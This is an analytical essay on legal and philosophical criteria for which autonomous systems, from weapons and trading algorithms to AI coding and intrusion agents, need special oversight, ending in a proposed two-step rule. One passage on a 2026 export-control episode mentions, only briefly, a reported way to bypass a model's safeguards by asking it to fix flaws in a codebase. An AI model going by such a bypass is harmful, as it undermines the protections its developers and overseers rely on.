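The cycle criterion puts a protective relay and a learning system that runs a regional grid in the same class, although only the learning system needs much new oversight. Lawyers, legislators and philosophers have used other properties to decide which systems need special rules, including how much harm a system could do, how much freedom it has, how predictable it is, how capable its underlying model is and what purpose it serves. Some could replace the cycle criterion, and others work better as additions to it.

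### Severity and reversibility

Under a severity criterion, a system needs oversight if one error could cause serious harm that nobody can undo, whether or not a person took part. The EU's AI Act uses a version of this criterion for additions to its list of high-risk uses. *Article 7*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists eleven factors the European Commission must consider, including how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, and whether anyone could easily correct or reverse it. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

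The severity criterion directs effort to the systems whose mistakes do the most harm. It also covers targeting software with a hurried approver, because the people in the building die whether or not a person approved the strike. But a rifle and a lorry can also kill, so severity alone doesn't distinguish machines that act by themselves, and it gives no reason to require more human judgement for one machine than for another.

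Severity also depends on what a system can reach. A coding agent that deletes files in a private copy of a web shop does no lasting harm, but it could if it had access to the live payment records. Delay can also make an action impossible to fully reverse. If a patient misses a dose while a hospital computer is disconnected, reconnecting it an hour later doesn't undo that.

### Scope in time, area and number of actions

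A scope criterion covers a system that may act without new approval for longer than a set time, over more than a set area, or more than a set number of times. The UN expert group and the ICRC use such figures to limit weapons that already count as autonomous, but a legislator could also use them in the definition itself.

The advantage is that an inspector can read the figures from a mission plan or a permission setting. They also put a ceiling on the damage:

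greatest total harm = number of actions allowed × greatest harm per action

A purchasing agent that may place 100 orders of up to 10,000 euros each can waste at most 1 million euros before someone renews its permission. However, the number of actions is not very useful as a criterion without considering how much harm each action can do. A Harpy drone can strike only once, but that strike could kill a bus full of people. A thermostat may switch a boiler thousands of times in a winter and, at worst, leave people a little cold.

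### Discretion and self-modification

Discretion is the range of actions that a machine may choose from after activation. Mitchell and colleagues' scale ranks agents by how much the model controls what the program does next, which is close to discretion. The argument for this criterion is that people have judged less in advance when they leave more choices to the machine. A relay can open a breaker or leave it closed, and engineers can test both responses, but an agent with a command line has more options than anyone could list.

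A landmine also has only two options, so it has as little discretion as a relay, but it is far more dangerous. A rule based on discretion would exempt the mine while covering an agent that writes poems.

Some definitions depend instead on whether a machine can change itself. Taddeo and Blanchard require an autonomous weapon to be able to change its internal states, and add that it may also be able to change its "transition rules", which determine how it gets from one state to the next. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the philosophers Lundgren and Wood object that this would prejudge the debate by making every autonomous weapon illegal by definition, because a weapon that can rewrite its own program after testing almost certainly couldn't pass the legal review required by Article 36.

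The objection is sound for a definition that requires learning, such as China's 2018 list, but Taddeo and Blanchard's definition makes learning optional. A weapon can also change its internal state without changing its program. A Harpy does this when it switches from searching to diving, and a lawyer can review both modes beforehand.

There is still a good reason to treat self-modifying machines separately, because their test results describe a version that no longer exists. Lundgren and Wood themselves suggest singling out such weapons for a ban before anyone fields them. As a general criterion, though, self-modification is much too narrow, because it leaves out the Phalanx, the mine and the Slammer worm. Software agents are harder to classify, because the model's parameters usually stay fixed during a task, but the notes the agent writes for itself change what it does later.

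### Predictability

A predictability criterion covers a system unless the people responsible for it can predict, with a set degree of confidence, what it will do in the conditions it will meet. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons relies on this idea, as does Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, which forbids attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Predictability explains better than any other property why engineers trust a relay but hesitate to trust a language model.

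This criterion is circular in the same way as exempting a tested relay, because testing is one of the duties it should trigger. Showing that a system is predictable can also take many tests. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the figure for a level 3 safety function in a chemical plant, a developer would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real conditions, which designers can misjudge, as the designers of Spain's load shedding did when they prepared for the wrong kind of emergency.

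A regulator could avoid the circularity by treating every new system as unpredictable until its developer shows otherwise, but it would still have to specify what the developer must predict. A mine predictably explodes when something heavy enough presses on it, but nobody can predict whose vehicle that will be. The criterion therefore has to concern outcomes, so the same gun may count as predictable at sea but not in a city.

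### The capability of the underlying model

A government can also control a model for its capabilities, before anyone has built an agent with it. The United States came close to this on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received an export-control directive concerning its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order suspended access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including the company's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department's letter.

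The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration in which this method found a few minor flaws that were already known. It argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

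The controls lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew them after his department evaluated what he called the "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach people who should not have them (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July. It would now hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to another model, Opus 4.8 (RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026)).

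The order applied regardless of autonomy. A programmer who checked every command lost access, and so did a company that ran the model unattended. This helps against hostile users, since their approval of each command protects nobody, but everyone else loses the model too. Anthropic, which had a commercial interest, spoke of recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. If Anthropic was right about the competing models, the order also did little to keep the ability from attackers.

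The episode is an imperfect test of a capability criterion because the government published no capability threshold for its controls, and the order restricted who could use the models. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a law would need a regularly updated threshold. It would not apply to a Harpy, a mine or a relay, which contain no general-purpose model.

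### Listed uses in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's definition of an AI system requires it to operate "with varying levels of autonomy". The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat a program as meeting this requirement if it produces a recommendation by itself, even if a person types in all the data. Only systems that people operate entirely by hand fail the requirement.

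The definition also requires an AI system to *infer* how to produce its outputs, which excludes much more. A program that only carries out rules written by people doesn't qualify, so a conventional relay or thermostat falls outside the Act even though it operates without human intervention.

Most of the Act's heavier duties depend on what a system is used for. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a system is high-risk if either it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment, such as a lift or a vehicle, or its provider intends it for a listed purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring. The listed areas include critical infrastructure, education, law enforcement and migration, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

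When the Commission considers extending the list, one of the eleven factors it looks at under Article 7 is how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it. The Commission can thus consider autonomy once for a whole kind of use, and a company that sorts job applications can know its software is on the list without arguing about whether a manager's click was a real decision.

A list omits uses that legislators did not foresee. The Commission can add uses only within the existing areas, so a new area needs new legislation. General-purpose agents fit the scheme badly because they have no single use. The agent that repairs a web shop is not on the list, though it could cancel a batch of payments.

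The high-risk duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set a start date of 2 August 2028 for safety components in products. It cited late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up the responsible authorities.

The Act also excludes systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* justifies this partly on the ground that international law governs defence. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* notes that national security, which is exempt, can be hard to separate from public security in practice.

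Weapons policy already relies on a list of its own, with weapons as the only entry.

### Definitions built from modules

Lundgren and Wood think the search for one correct definition is a mistake. In their draft of November 2026, they propose a base definition, with modules added for particular purposes. The base covers machine-based weapon systems that, if they function properly, can identify, select and engage targets after activation without human input at the time. "Machine-based" excludes animals, such as the bats the United States considered using to carry incendiary devices in the Second World War. The condition about functioning properly means that the rules still cover a weapon while its sensor is broken.

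The paper describes ten kinds of module, including the level of autonomy, lethality, whether the weapon targets people or objects, whether it works in a swarm, and whether it operates in computer networks. The module for functions uses the American military's steps of an attack: finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. A Harpy can do every step except assessing, because it destroys itself when it engages, while a Phalanx also checks whether it has hit.

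Adding modules to a base definition is useful because each duty can then have its own definition. Legal review could apply to everything under the base definition, and the ICRC's proposed ban could apply to the base plus the module for weapons that target people. Paragraph 25 has to cover every duty with a single definition. Lundgren and Wood also find the UN wording too broad because even a weapon that attacks only objects is "capable of" killing, for example when debris from an intercepted missile falls on a town. They would call a weapon lethal only if it was designed to be. This would reintroduce the designer's purpose as a criterion, which the Chair of the UN talks had ruled out.

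The framework specifies where a level of autonomy goes in a definition, but whoever writes the definition chooses the scale. Governments would also have to agree on which modules each duty uses. Lundgren and Wood ask them to be open about their political aims while they do this, which seems optimistic after the dispute over "identify". The modules are likely to be more useful to officials drafting detailed rules under a treaty than to diplomats negotiating the treaty.

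### Ten cases

The table applies the cycle criterion and five rivals to ten cases from the earlier sections. "Yes" means that the criterion would place the system under oversight. The thresholds are only illustrative:

- Severity: one error could kill someone or do other serious harm that nobody can undo.
- Scope: the system may act for more than a day, or more than 1,000 times, without new approval.
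- Discretion: it chooses among actions that nobody listed beforehand.
- Unpredictability: testers can't establish what will happen in nearly all the conditions it will meet.
- Capability: it depends on one of the most capable general-purpose models.

| Case | Cycle | Severity | Scope | Discretion | Unpredictability | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not at sea | No |
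| Harpy drone | Yes | Yes | No | No | In long searches | No |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Targeting software with hurried approval | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Worm (Slammer) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Intrusion agent with a few approvals | Between approvals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agent on automatic approval (200 calls) | Yes | If it can reach live systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
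| Trading algorithm | Yes | Without working limits | Yes | No | In combination with others | No |
| Protective relay | Yes | Rarely | Yes | No | In combination with others | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Two of the criteria have no column because they would cover none of the ten systems. The first is whether a system rewrites its own rules, which none of the ten does in its usual form. The second is whether the AI Act would class it as high-risk. The Act would exclude the first four because they are military, the worm, the relay and the thermostat because they follow fixed rules, and the remaining three because they don't serve a listed use. A relay that used machine learning could count as high-risk, because the European Commission treats AI safety components in the supply of electricity that way.

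The mine and the relay have the same entries for the cycle, scope, discretion and capability. They differ in severity and unpredictability, which is why people want to restrict mines and install relays.

Hurried approval keeps the targeting software outside both the cycle criterion and the scope criterion, because each approval restarts the time that the scope criterion measures. The severity criterion doesn't depend on approval, so it covers the software.

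Judging severity by a single action would understate the harm Slammer did. Each infected computer was easy to repair, and the harm came from repetition, which the scope criterion measures. But that criterion also covers the thermostat and leaves out the Phalanx, so using it alone would be absurd.

The same two agents qualify under discretion and capability here, but the two criteria could give different results for other systems. A weak model has a lot of discretion if it has unrestricted access to a command line, while even a very capable model has little if it only fills in one field of a form.

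### A two-step rule

None of the columns sorts all ten cases sensibly, so it is worth trying a combination. A simple one has two steps:

1. Can the system complete the cycle for this task without needing a human step?
2. If so, could an error do serious harm that nobody can undo before a person has time to understand it and step in?

Weapons-style oversight applies only if the answer to both questions is yes. The second step combines severity with a short intervention window. It counts all the harm the system can do before someone stops it, so it accounts for repeated harm.

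- The Phalanx, the Harpy and the mine are covered, as they should be.
- The thermostat and, in normal conditions, the relay drop out at the second step.
- A trading algorithm drops out if working limits cap its losses at an amount the firm can pay. Knight Capital's faulty server would have been covered.
- The coding agent is covered if it can reach live payments, but not if it works on a private copy.
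- Slammer is covered if legislators count a widespread interruption of services as serious harm. NotPetya, which wrecked computers, is covered in any case.
- The intrusion agent is covered for what it does between approvals, because it can copy confidential data in seconds and nobody can take the data back.

On a power grid, the rule can cover an agent's control of a fast battery and leave out its control of a slow gas-fired station.

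The rule's clearest mistake is to exclude the targeting software. The software would easily meet the second condition, because an error can kill a school full of children and a missile strike can't be undone. But it fails the first condition because a person approved the strike. Reversing the order of the conditions doesn't help, since a system has to meet both. Replacing the first condition with the SCHUFA test could cover the software, but the separate duty proposed earlier for all software that recommends targets would be a simpler fix.

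The rule also does not cover harm that no single system causes. Each relay in Spain would have been excluded at the second step, but together the relays helped black out two countries.

The second step could let a navy exempt a ship's gun from oversight by claiming that it expects only slow missiles, which leave an operator time to stop the gun. It would be safer to presume that every weapon meets the second condition. The rule would then give the same results for weapons as the cycle criterion, and the second step would matter only for other machines.

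### Whether added conditions make evasion easier

Each additional condition gives a builder another way to argue that a system falls outside the rule. Suppose this argument succeeds for any one condition in a fifth of cases. A rule with one condition then covers 80% of the systems it should. A rule that requires a system to meet three conditions covers only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, if the builder's chances of success on each condition are independent.

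Governments have used demanding definitions in this way. China's 2018 support for a ban rested on criteria that Hepworth and colleagues call technologically and logically implausible. Lundgren and Wood think Britain designed its 2017 definition for a political purpose. Britain replaced it with a less demanding definition in 2022, but still declared in the new document that it had no armed autonomous aircraft.

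The AI Act has similar exemptions. Software on the list isn't classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. The provider judges this itself, but it must record its reasons before selling the system and show them to national authorities on request. A company that sells recruitment software could therefore claim that a manager makes the real decision, just as an army could claim that a hurried approver does. The July 2026 amendment also confirmed an exemption based on timing. A maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk model before the duties begin can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design.

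The objection is strongest against conditions that depend on what a builder says about its intentions, and much weaker against conditions that a builder can escape only by making the system safer. To escape the second step of the rule, a trading firm would have to connect its position limit to something that blocks orders, and a software company would have to keep its agent away from live payments, both of which a regulator should welcome.

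The intervention window is easier to manipulate, because a company can assume an alert operator who understands every alarm. Regulators could measure it by planting errors late in a normal shift, with the company's ordinary staff on duty. They could also treat any system that completes the cycle as covered until its builder shows, with test results, that its errors do little harm or that people can stop them in time. The second step would then work like the exemptions in the US directive, which a program has to document. Makers of relays and thermostats shouldn't have to prove the same thing thousands of times, so regulators could exempt well-understood types of device as a group and publish the list.
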